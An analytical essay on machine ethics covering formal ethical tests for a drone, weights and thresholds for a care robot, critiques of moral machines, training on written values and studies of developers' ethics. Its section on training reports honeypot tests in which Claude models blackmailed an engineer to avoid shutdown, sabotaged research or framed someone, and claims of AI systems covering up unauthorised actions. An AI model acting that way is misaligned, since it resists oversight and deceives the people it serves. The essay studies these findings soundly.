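Under the utilitarian test, one decision is better than another only if both its good and its bad results are preferable. At first the test gave no answer, because the program had no way to compare people with military equipment. The designers then added a rule that anything concerning humans outranks anything concerning goods, which made blocking the missile acceptable and carrying on unacceptable. They admit that this rule ignores quantity, so a minor injury to one civilian would outweigh the loss of any number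 of factories.

The duty-based test depends only on whether the decision itself is good, neutral or bad. Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that both decisions were good, so both passed the test and the drone had no basis for choosing between them.

The remaining test uses the doctrine of double effect, a long-standing principle for actions that have both good and bad effects. According to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), the doctrine permits such an action if nobody intends the harm, the harm is not the means to the benefit, and the benefit is significantly greater than the harm. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that their machine never wishes for anything bad, so they leave out intention. They also require the decision to be good or neutral in itself, and they accept a harm that is about as important as the benefit. Two manufacturers that both program the doctrine could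 therefore sell machines that make different decisions in the same situation.

Blocking the missile fails this test because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. The test thus forbids a machine to sacrifice itself for people, and Bonnemains and colleagues wonder whether this is just what people should expect of a machine. Blocking the missile fails only because they had earlier listed the loss of the drone as a harm.

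Whether carrying on passes depends on how the designers compare a set of harms with a set of benefits. They tried two rules:

- Every harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit. They assumed that harming the civilians is proportionate to protecting the factory, so carrying on is acceptable.
- Every benefit must have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. Harming the civilians is not proportionate to keeping the drone intact, so carrying on is unacceptable.

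The rule about every benefit is hard to defend. Carrying on would pass if its only benefit were protecting the factory, but it fails because the drone also survives and completes its mission. The rule can also miss a serious harm when a lesser one accompanies it. In another of their examples, an agent pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. They list two harms, the man's death and the agent becoming a murderer. They treat only the death as proportionate to saving five lives, but that is enough to satisfy the rule.

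So a choice that looks technical determines whether the drone may let the missile hit. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that no single theory is enough and that their formal method mainly helps people find where the designers' own values entered the program. This is an advantage over a vague promise that a machine is ethical, because a critic can object to a particular line of the program.

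### Weights and thresholds

In the same special issue, Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that a machine should keep a separate score for each objective and choose by a rule that need not be a sum. Many AI systems instead choose the action with the highest single score, so a designer who cares about several things has to add them up first. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reached a similar view by surveying systems that researchers had built. They call ethical reasoning "inherently multi-objective" because every system in the survey had to allow for several ethical concerns that could conflict.

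Suppose the woman has not taken her heart tablet, and the care robot has two options. In action A, it follows her from room to room repeating the reminder, and messages her daughter and the nurse. In action B, it reminds her once and adds a note to the nurse's evening list. The designers score A at 10 for getting the tablet taken and −6 for harm to her privacy and independence. They score B at 4 and −1 on the same two measures.

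A robot that adds the scores with equal weight chooses A, by 4 to 3. A robot with a rule that the harm score may not fall below −2 chooses B, because the rule excludes A.

The designer can also make a sum favour B by giving harm more weight. If the weight on harm is w, A scores 10 − 6w and B scores 4 − w. The scores are equal when w is 1.2, and B scores higher when w is above that. With a threshold, any limit above −6 and no higher than −1 produces B. A limit of −6 or lower also allows A, and a limit above −1 rules out both actions and leaves the robot with nothing to do. Whoever picks the weight or the threshold therefore decides how much badgering this woman should put up with before the robot has even reached her flat, and the robot only does the arithmetic. Whoever scored the harm of A at −6 also made part of that decision.

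The designer's choice between a weight of 1.3 and a threshold matters even if both give the same answer here, as a further option shows. In action C, the robot reminds her twice and messages the nurse straight away, which scores 5 for the task and −2 for harm.

| Action | Task | Harm | Sum, harm weight 1 | Sum, harm weight 1.2 | Sum, harm weight 2 | Allowed if harm may not fall below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
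| A | 10 | −6 | 4 | 2.8 | −2 | No |
| B | 4 | −1 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 5 | −2 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 | Yes, and chosen for its higher task score |

No weight ranks C first, because C beats B only if w is below 1 and beats A only if w is above 1.25. Yet C is a sensible compromise, and the threshold rule selects it. A threshold also applies however high the task score is, whereas in a sum a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of harm. But a threshold is rigid, since a limit of −2 would exclude an action scored at −2.1 even if it saved her life.

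Dennis and Fisher survey systems that use both kinds of rule. Alan Winfield and colleagues built small robots that simulate the results of each possible movement, then combine the danger to humans, the danger to the robot and progress towards its goal in a weighted sum. In ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft, the designers instead rank plans by the ethical principles each plan would violate. Its developers used model checking, an automated method of proof, to show that ETHAN selects a plan that breaks a principle only when every other available plan is worse. This proves that the program follows the ranking, but somebody still had to decide that the ranking was right.

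Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, object that the coefficients in a weighted sum are rather arbitrary. In their example, a robot looking after a child has to compare the pleasure of playing with the pleasure of a sweet, and both with the child's health and education. The objection is right in that no instrument can measure these weights. But "arbitrary" is a little harsh, because a designer can ask parents or patients about a weight, give reasons for it and change it when it produces bad results.

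### Learning a principle from ethicists

A designer who doesn't want to set the threshold alone can ask professional ethicists about particular cases and have a program work out the rule. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built GenEth to do this. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Ethicists consider cases in which two actions are possible and judge which is preferable.
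2. Each action receives a score for every relevant ethical feature, such as harm to the patient or respect for her autonomy. Subtracting one action's scores from the other's gives one number per feature.
3. A learning algorithm searches for inequalities that separate the cases where the ethicists preferred one action from those where they preferred the other. These inequalities are the principle.
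4. In a new case, the program calculates the differences and applies the principle to them.

The principle might, for instance, favour an action that is more than two points worse for privacy when the alternative is more than one point worse for safety. The Andersons and a colleague later connected GenEth to a simulator for small humanoid Nao robots. The simulated robot repeatedly chose among six actions, including recharging itself, reminding a patient about medication and notifying an overseer, by comparing them on eight ethical features. It could justify a choice by reporting how two actions differed and citing the principle.

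The method moves the moral choice but does not remove it. In the tablet example, A is six points better than B for the task and causes five points more harm. Suppose the ethicists prefer B, but prefer the more effective action in another case where it is again six points better and causes only one extra point of harm. The boundary must lie somewhere between one and five extra points, but no ethicist has said where, so the algorithm sets it. When the more effective action would cause three extra points of harm, the robot then acts on a moral judgement that nobody consciously made, unless the designers notice the gap and go back to the ethicists with more cases.

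Bonnemains and colleagues also object that a general rule drawn from examples may be wrong in ethics because so much depends on context. They doubt that any set of examples would yield the right law for the man on the bridge. The objection is much weaker for missed tablets, where one case usually resembles the last. A more serious problem for a care robot is that its list of features may be incomplete. If nobody thought to include loneliness, the robot will treat a woman who has seen no one for a week just like a woman whose daughter is in the next room.

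### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Also in 2018, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons that machine ethicists had given for building machines that take moral considerations into account, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. The reasons were that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, are necessary for public trust, would prevent immoral use, would reason about morality better than people do, and would help people to understand their own morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins found none of these good enough, and argued that nobody should develop such machines for sale until machine ethicists offered better ones. In 2019, eight machine ethicists and commentators, including Poulsen and Byford, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*.

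Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the claim that moral machines are inevitable. They distinguish a machine that is only present in a morally charged situation from one to which people delegate a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that advises a person on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the person makes the final decision. Machines can therefore be used in more and more such situations without anyone having to make them moral agents.

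The Andersons accept the distinction. They think people will inevitably build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and they would keep humans involved where people disagree about the ethics. Adam Poulsen does not argue that moral machines are inevitable either. He expects a shortage of carers to make them necessary in healthcare, within predetermined limits, and he would exclude surgical robots because an ethical decision during an operation could injure the patient. Fabio Fossa argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, giving it to an autonomous machine necessarily gives the machine a moral role. Ben Byford adds that in many settings, such as driving, events move too fast for a person to consider anything.

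Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have the stronger argument. Fossa's argument works only if the task can't be divided, and often it can. A nurse handing out tablets notices the missed dose and also decides whether to override the woman's wish to be left alone. A care company can use a robot to detect the missed dose and leave the decision to the nurse. Byford's point about speed is sound for cars, but after a missed heart tablet there is usually time for a phone call. The shortage of carers is a harder problem, because a nurse with too many patients will start dismissing the robot's reports. Even so, the shortage supports Poulsen's limited claim about care and adds little to the case for moral machines in general.

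Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, give a more careful version of the argument that moral machines would prevent harm. They distinguish machines that behave acceptably from machines that can reason about ethics, and hold that the reasoning is useful only as a means to the behaviour. Such reasoning is often unnecessary. A factory control system that must stop whenever a person walks in may have difficulty recognising a person, but once it has done so, no ethical problem remains. Cave and colleagues think that ethical reasoning becomes important under what they call moral complexity, where human ethicists cannot write one fully specific rule and the possible situations are too varied to list in advance. One of their examples is a health-care robot that has to judge whether a reminder about medicine is proper care or undue paternalism.

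This is a much better test than whether a machine is autonomous. A robot that offers one woman the same tablets every morning probably doesn't need ethical reasoning, because she, her doctor and her nurse could quickly agree on a rule. But a robot that helps many people with dementia to eat, wash and go out might need it.

Some machine ethicists also hope that a machine would reason without human biases and self-interest. Cave and colleagues give the example of software that tells a person committed to mitigating climate change that ordering a beef steak is inconsistent with that commitment. But such software only gives advice, and good advice from a machine is not a reason to let a robot decide. Génova and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite a proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will harm humans. The proof is correct, but it affects this dispute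 less than it may seem to, because developers can still prove useful things about a particular program, as they did with ETHAN.

The hope that moral machines would teach people about morality is the easiest to defend. Susan Leigh Anderson argues that philosophers have to face a theory's implications when they state it precisely enough for a computer, and the drone's strange rule about benefits is a good example. Winfield, another of the 2019 respondents, values the research for a similar reason but doubts that using such machines in the real world is wise. His position hardly conflicts with van Wynsberghe and Robbins's, because their demand concerned machines for sale.

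Cave and colleagues then list four risks. The first is that an ethical machine may fail or that someone may corrupt it. They take seriously Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield's suggestion that ethical reasoning may be especially easy to corrupt. A robot that scores harm in order to avoid it can use the same scores to pursue it. In the tablet example, if a hacker reverses the sign of the weight, A scores 16 and B scores 5, and the robot systematically harasses the woman. A tablet box with an alarm has no such setting. Ethical reasoning meant to prevent immoral use could therefore enable it, which is a strong reason to prefer simple machines where they will do.

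The second risk is what Cave and colleagues call value imperialism, in which one group's values spread through a widely used product. A threshold that makes a robot overbearing does so in every flat that has one, whereas an overbearing nurse affects only one round of patients. The risk is greatest if some moral conflicts have no correct answer, because the machine must still act, and every user is then subject to its designers' choice.

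The third is that a machine capable of moral reasoning might itself deserve moral consideration, so that people could no longer simply switch it off. This applies least to the early systems, because Cave and colleagues thought it unlikely that the machines of 2018 could suffer, and a machine is no more likely to suffer because it compares eight scores.

The last risk they describe is that people will lose the ability or the willingness to make moral judgements. If the robot always decides when to press a patient to take her medicine, care staff may never learn to judge it themselves. The robot will then hand over the strangest and most urgent cases to people with little practice. Pilots and drivers face the same problem with other kinds of automation, but care staff also need moral judgement to recognise that the robot has made a mistake. A navigation failure is obvious when the driver arrives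 in the wrong town, whereas a robot that has started to leave people alone slightly too often may seem considerate for months. Of the four risks, this one most supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins, since it arises even when the robot works well.

### Training on written values

Language models have since brought machine reasoning about moral questions into ordinary use, though the dispute remains unsettled. Developers train these models rather than programming in a theory or setting a threshold for each case. Some now write down the values they want and train the model on that text. The best-known example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning, where a model imitates example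 answers, and reinforcement learning.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured how several kinds of training affect a model's behavior in ethical tests. The company's Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests, called honeypots, give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers count how often the model chooses the unethical option. They averaged the results of three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the experiments gave extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, both older models. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4, with the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

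| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

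The small improvement from 22% to 15% is surprising, because every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone. The comparison supports this, but the improvement from the examples with reasoning may come partly from the particular values they expressed and not from ethical reasoning as such. To obtain those examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training. In the most successful version, they told the model to oppose deception, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans.

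The advice data gives better evidence that the training carries over to new situations, because in it a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the model itself is tempted and can act. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitation honeypots. Most of the effect came from one step in preparing the data, in which Claude reread each draft answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

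In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories in which AI systems behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, yet the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A 19% blackmail rate is still high, and even 1% would be worrying in a system with millions of users. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they do not fully understand why the methods work. They also warn that training directly on imitation honeypots can hide a problem by improving the score on that test without making the model much better elsewhere. A manufacturer choosing a model for the care robot would learn from these figures that the model rarely blackmails engineers in fictional scenarios, but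 someone would have to test separately whether it would gradually stop reporting missed tablets.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside the company's models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

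The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over well and some did not, and they reported the methods that had worked best. Lindsey judged the whole effort, drawing on more recent models and real incidents. His judgement should carry more weight in deciding how far to trust a model in a new setting, because a patient's home is unlike any of the honeypots. The experiments are more useful for deciding how to train the next model. Anthropic had already applied these methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so a failure to try them cannot explain Lindsey's doubts.

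Training on a text also makes the moral choice harder to find than a threshold of −2, which a critic can read and dispute. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution with contributions from several Claude models, and another Claude model rewrote the training answers to fit its own reading of the text. The result is spread across the numerical weights of a neural network, so if the robot respects the woman's privacy too much, there is no line of the program to correct.

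### Where a company's constitution belongs

Anthropic's constitution for Claude belongs mainly to Dignum's ethics by design, because Anthropic uses it to shape how Claude reasons and acts. It lists values and rules, as a code of conduct does, but the codes in her ethics for design are for the people who develop and use AI, while the constitution describes how the machine should behave. The experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, which check what the training does, are closer to ethics in design.

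One part of the constitution does not fit this answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the constitution makes Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes the final authority. The constitution also ranks those whose instructions Claude should follow, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products on Claude, then the people who use those products. This ranking distributes power among organisations and people. Dignum's definition of ethics by design concerns reasoning inside a machine, so it is little help in judging whether that distribution is fair. If the care robot ran on such a model, the model supplier would come first, the manufacturer or the care company second and the woman last, while the public authority that licensed the robot would have no rank.

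## What studies since 2018 show about relying on the ethics of designers

A company that trains a machine on written values still depends on the people who write those values, train the machine and test it. Codes of conduct and the other measures in Dignum's ethics for design protect the woman with the care robot only if they change what these people do. Since 2018, researchers have looked for such a change in an experiment, in interviews and in the files that developers write for their own use. They have found little sign of it, but most of the studies are small and none followed a product from design into people's homes.

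### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decision making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and received a link to the full text. All participants then considered 11 difficult situations at work, many adapted from programmers' posts in an online forum. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they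 were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could download the company's data to a personal drive in order to keep working at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to do this, as did six of the 56 who had not.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a rough calculation suggests that a standard test would probably have detected an effect only if the code changed about a quarter of the answers to a question. The comparison group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what a code adds to such a reminder. McNamara and colleagues note that several experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while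 others found no effect. They also note that they measured intentions, not behaviour.

Another situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. The response counts imply that 12 of the students and 42 of the professionals were willing to write such software, including 43% of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics and 38% of those who had not. When the questionnaire later asked about news stories, 19 students mentioned the scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that infamous cases may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. This is plausible, but students who follow such news may simply be more careful people, and only one professional mentioned the scandal.

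Some Volkswagen engineers raised objections to the software with their managers but did not go to the authorities. They apparently knew that it was wrong, so they would have learned little from a clearer code of ethics. They lacked either the will to take the matter further or a safe way to do so.

### Ethics training

There is little evidence that training works better than a code. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports that computing students with ethics training valued it slightly more (coefficient 0.11). Training was associated somewhat more strongly (0.17) with techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems. These are correlations, so the courses may not have caused either attitude. But they are a reason not to assume that a course has only good effects. An engineer who leaves it more confident that a robot can cure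 loneliness may ask fewer questions about the robot.

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports benefits from discussions among three people and three AI agents. The study compared participants before and after the discussions but had no control group, and the paper warns that short-term gains from ethics training do not necessarily last. Courses may also reach few of the people who build systems. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a programme of three-hour sessions that its organisers piloted eleven times, mostly with students, policymakers and people who review the ethics of research. Only one session, attended by 15 people, was for working AI researchers, engineers and developers.

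### Concern without action in three healthcare projects

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, interviewed eight people who were building AI for healthcare in Finland. One team was making a tool to detect social marginalisation, another a diagnostic tool that used speech recognition, and another a tool for indoor navigation. They chose healthcare because they expected developers there to think about ethics more than most. They organised the study around Dignum's accountability, responsibility and transparency, and her categories of ethics in design and ethics for design. They left out ethics by design because they were studying how people develop systems. They then compared each developer's concerns with what the developer had done about them.

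The developers had worries but had done little about them. No team used a formal method for considering ethics or had discussed how its system might affect the people around it. Several interviewees said they were only making a prototype, though the teams were already testing these prototypes with real customers. One member of the marginalisation team accepted that the tool might misdirect public money or lead a school to do something useless, but added that "no one is going to die because of it". Most of the developers seem to have thought of such harms only when the interviewer asked.

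They were much better at anything that already counted as good software practice. All three teams recorded who made each decision and when. They also took code errors seriously, though mostly those that appeared during development. No team had a plan for a system that behaved unexpectedly after release, for example because it had learned from new data. The care robot failed in this way when it learned to stop reporting missed tablets.

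Developers on the diagnostic tool thought the transparency of its algorithms might matter, but nobody had made it a formal requirement, so their managers gave it no time or money. The marginalisation team understood its own algorithms because it had the mathematical skill to write them and a business reason to do so. In all three projects, then, teams did ethical work when it coincided with some other aim.

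Vakkuri and colleagues overstate their result when they write of the "complete ignorance" of ethical consideration, because their own interviews show concern about harm and about the security of patients' data. They also cite the ACM experiment as evidence that developers had not changed their ways of working, but that experiment measured only answers to a questionnaire. Their sample was small, Finnish and mostly junior, and they warn that the Finnish words for accountability and responsibility may not match the English ones. The study shows how concern can fail to become action, but not how often this happens.

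### How people who build and sell AI agents reason

Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, asked how practitioners justify their decisions. They interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision). Each half-hour interview covered three hypothetical cases, divided into ten parts that mostly grew more troubling. In the first case, a sales agent uses aggressive but legal tactics to hurry customers into buying. In the second, a scheduling agent gives more work to people willing to work irregular hours, and so favours men, younger workers and people without children. In the third, a purchasing agent switches to suppliers with lower emissions, which the client thinks is a fault.

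Roberts and Zarrin had expected people to weigh values such as fairness against privacy. Most participants rarely did. They reasoned in three other styles:

- Customer-centric reasoning appeals to the law, to business results and to the customer's right to decide. One software engineer asked whether a note-taking program would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery.
- Design-centric reasoning looks for technical safeguards and for points where a person must approve a decision.
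- Ethics-centric reasoning appeals to fairness and the good of society, even where neither the law nor the customer demands anything. In the words of one product manager, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong".

Most people kept largely to one style of reasoning. The product manager just quoted used ethics-centric reasoning in eight of the ten parts. Another usually reasoned from the customer's point of view and made an ethical argument only where it also served the company. Technical staff often favoured safeguards, while some product and project staff focused on customers and others on ethics.

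The engineer's style could matter a lot to the woman with the robot. A customer-centric engineer might let the care company choose how readily the robot stops reporting missed doses. A design-centric engineer might require the nurse to confirm the change, and an ethics-centric one might refuse to sell a robot that could learn to stop reporting missed heart tablets. Roberts and Zarrin recommend that companies use all three styles when making decisions. This is sensible, though the study did not test whether mixed teams make better decisions.

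The three styles are also less distinct than they look. Roberts and Zarrin quote one engineering manager as an example of design-centric reasoning, then later describe the same person as consistently customer-focused. They acknowledge that some answers could fit several categories and recommend that future studies have more than one person categorize them. With 11 participants, the study provides only weak evidence of a link between style and job.

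### What developers write for coding agents

Many developers now use coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, and keep instruction files for them alongside the code. These files show what developers ask for when no interviewer is present. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, looked at 25 projects and found a few instructions about matters such as fairness and accessibility. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, then examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on the software-sharing site GitHub.

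Gao and colleagues used two language models to find statements that matched any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 85% of the files the models flagged did contain such a statement, and that the models flagged 89% of the files that contained one. By this method, 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects contained at least one ethics-related statement. They also read 679 of the files closely to see what was requested in the statements.

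| Principle | Share of all files | Most common kind of instruction in the files read closely |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before acting |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Explain actions, decisions and consequences |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% | Protect sensitive data, such as passwords |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid causing damage while working |
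| Fairness | 5.6% | Support different languages and regions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Keep people the authors of their work |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Leave the agent's decisions open to challenge |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the burden on the project's community |

These instructions mostly serve the people who make the software. In the close reading, 57% of the samples mentioned developers, maintainers (the people who look after a project and accept changes to it) or other community members, while 20% mentioned end users or society. Society and the environment appeared almost only under wellbeing, the rarest principle. None of the 93 fairness files dealt with discrimination or bias, although the principle explicitly covers discrimination. They covered translation, access for people with disabilities, and sometimes users with less expertise.

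Accountability was also narrow. Of the 95 accountability files, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but only 15 required someone to review its output. A developer can approve a plan in seconds and never notice a faulty result. Of 15 files about crediting AI for its work, six included instructions to remove any trace of the agent's involvement.

The 39.4% figure probably overstates how much developers think about ethics, because Gao and colleagues counted any statement whose content matched a principle. An instruction to run the tests before finishing could count under reliability even if its author was thinking only of bugs. On the other hand, the files guide work inside a project, so they naturally mention developers more than strangers, and an instruction may benefit people it doesn't name. The sample leaves out private company projects, which might include the care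 robot's. No one has tested whether agents follow these instructions, almost all of which are in prose. Only 1.4% of the ethics-related files were of more technical kinds, such as settings and scripts, some of which can block an action outright.

Coding agents may also weaken the ethics of the people who use them. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and raised the open question of whether developers who rely on agents stop noticing ethical choices. For example, an agent that adds a feature may also decide how long to keep users' data, and a developer who approves the whole change may never realise there was a decision to make.

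### Practical wisdom

If written codes have so little effect, one response is to look for people of better character. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, judges an action partly by the character it comes from. A good action has to suit the circumstances and be done for the right reasons. A person needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation requires, to act this way. Aristotle thought people acquire good character by practice, under the guidance of others, much as they learn a craft.

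Philosophers in this tradition have applied the idea to all three of Dignum's levels. Under ethics by design, they hold that a machine cannot become virtuous because, although it may acquire knowledge, it has no desires to train into good habits. Under ethics in design, they focus on the machine's developers, who have to understand where it will work and need concrete standards to know what others expect of them. Under ethics for design, they recommend education through cases and stories, with an ethicist available throughout a project.

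A project on responsibility, led by the philosopher Mihaela Constantinescu from 2020 to 2022, reached a similar view of machines. One of its members writes on the website of SEFI, a European society for engineering education, that nobody can make an AI system accountable and that responsibility remains purely human.

Several of the findings fit this view. Someone who believes in practical wisdom would expect a page of rules to change few decisions and a vivid case like Volkswagen's to change more. The Finnish developers needed to notice that a system on trial with real customers was no longer just a prototype, and they did not need another rule for that. They began to see possible harms when an interviewer asked the right question, so regular conversations with an ethicist might have helped.

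The coding-agent files are a harder case, because virtue ethics expects people to learn good habits within a community. Open-source developers seem to have learned some. One file limits an agent to ten proposed changes a day so that human reviewers can keep up, and another includes a reminder that the people who report faults are real and took the time to do so. But this community consists largely of other developers and does not include the woman with the heart tablets, so its members can become more considerate towards colleagues without thinking of her. A defender of virtue ethics can answer that a wise developer would consider people outside that community, and that training should bring developers into contact with patients. That is a good answer, but it requires someone other than the developer to arrange and pay for the contact.

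Supporters of this approach also concede that even a virtuous developer cannot guarantee that a machine that learns will always decide ethically, and that people can hardly develop good character in an organisation that rewards bad conduct.

### How much freedom designers have

Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, examined how far methods for ethical design allow for pressures on designers. They sorted 18 influential methods by how much freedom designers are assumed to have. In high-freedom methods, design is mainly a technical task that designers lead. In moderate-freedom methods, it is a political task in which several groups influence the result. In low-freedom methods, culture and institutions are taken to largely determine what designers do.

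Twelve of the methods assumed that designers have high freedom, six assumed moderate freedom, and none assumed low freedom. Value-sensitive design, which Dignum recommended in 2017, is in the high group because it assumes that designers can identify the relevant values and build them into the product. Even design justice, which begins from the way power shapes society, assumes moderate freedom. Donia and Shaw also reviewed 13 critiques of such methods, and only one treated designers' freedom as low.

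They think this leads the methods to neglect whatever constrains designers, such as managers' incentives and consumers' expectations, and they want designers and researchers to try to change these constraints. They admit that this advice is somewhat paradoxical, since it assumes designers are free to follow it. Their review is evidence about what writers on design assume. It didn't measure how free any working designer is, and they sorted the methods based on their own reading of each one.

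The Finnish projects support Donia and Shaw's argument, because managers there provided nothing for transparency even though developers thought it might matter. The Volkswagen case also supports it, because the engineers' objections went no further than their managers. If Roberts and Zarrin are right that people's reasoning tends to follow their jobs, that is also consistent with the argument.

But lack of freedom can't be the whole explanation. The professionals in the ACM experiment had no real manager and no job to lose, yet 40% agreed to write software that cheats an inspection. Gao and colleagues found no line about discrimination in the instruction files they read closely, though adding one would take a minute in many open-source projects. In these cases the developers were free to do better, and either did not see the problem or did not mind it.

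It is therefore reasonable to ask designers for tasks that fit into an ordinary working week, and to ask their managers to allow time for those tasks. The care robot's engineers could write a test that fails whenever the robot withholds a report. Before each trial, they could also record who might be harmed if the robot's behaviour changed after release. The Finnish teams already kept records and fixed errors routinely, so engineers are more likely to do tasks like these than to act on a general appeal to conscience. But if the test fails and a manager releases the robot anyway, the engineers can do little except object, and the woman's protection then depends on the legal duties of the firms involved.

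## Adding users, service providers and regulators

When a manager releases a robot that failed its test, someone in the firm at least knows who decided. Once the robot is in the woman's flat, organisations that didn't design it also make decisions about it, and a list of designers and machines leaves them out. The care company chooses how easily a nurse can dismiss a report, and the model supplier replaces its model with a newer version. The authority decides whether a six-week trial is long enough for a licence.

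According to *AI-as-a-service* (2026), a buyers' guide from the law firm RPC, most AI products that businesses buy rely at least partly on models that another company built and hosts, because many such tools would cost too much to develop from scratch. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this arrangement an algorithmic supply chain, in which several organisations, linked by the data that pass between them, produce, deploy and use a system.

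Methods written for designers do not cover everyone in this chain. In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) discuss why practical tools for ethical design have achieved so little. A tool may reveal that a dataset is biased without making clear who has to correct it. Developers often treat the tool as a test to pass once, although other organisations may later use the system for purposes its makers did not foresee. Morley and colleagues want people to check whether they are developing the right system, whether they are developing it in the right way, and whether it still works properly after release. The care robot's designers could have done the first two checks perfectly and found nothing, because the robot had not yet learned to keep quiet, and only someone with access to the running robot could do the third.

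The extension of Dignum's scheme to these other parties came from several works, two of which appeared before she had named her levels. These works gave the new parties quite different roles. Some simply widened the older two-part division. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems*, divide the field into the ethics of machines and a much larger branch about how people should behave, which includes manufacturers and operators as well as developers.

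### Three groups that need convincing

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a person may want to behave well, but a machine's motive for doing so always comes from other people. It sorts these people into designers, users and the regulators who keep order in society. The paper came out of a 2016 seminar, and its nine contributors included Winfield, Slavkovik and Matthias, who had described the responsibility gap.

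Each group needs its own kind of evidence that the machine behaves properly:

- Designers, who include the engineers maintaining the system, need ways to find the faults that remain. They also need a system that they can open up and improve.
- Users, owners and customers need to know that the machine will follow norms they accept, within the law. They also need an accurate idea of its abilities, which early marketing tends to exaggerate.
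- Regulators need proof that the machine meets a standard. Charisi and colleagues put insurers in this group, because insurers have to know who is liable. They expect liability to be split, perhaps between the manufacturer, the operator and the machine's surroundings.

For transparency, they add lawyers and ethicists, who may have to argue about the machine in court, and society at large, which has to decide what machines it wants. They propose features for different audiences. The user of a care robot might choose between a few preset levels of privacy, though many people would keep the manufacturer's default. The robot might also have a button marked "Why did you do that?". An "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, would record the robot's internal reasoning for accident investigators.

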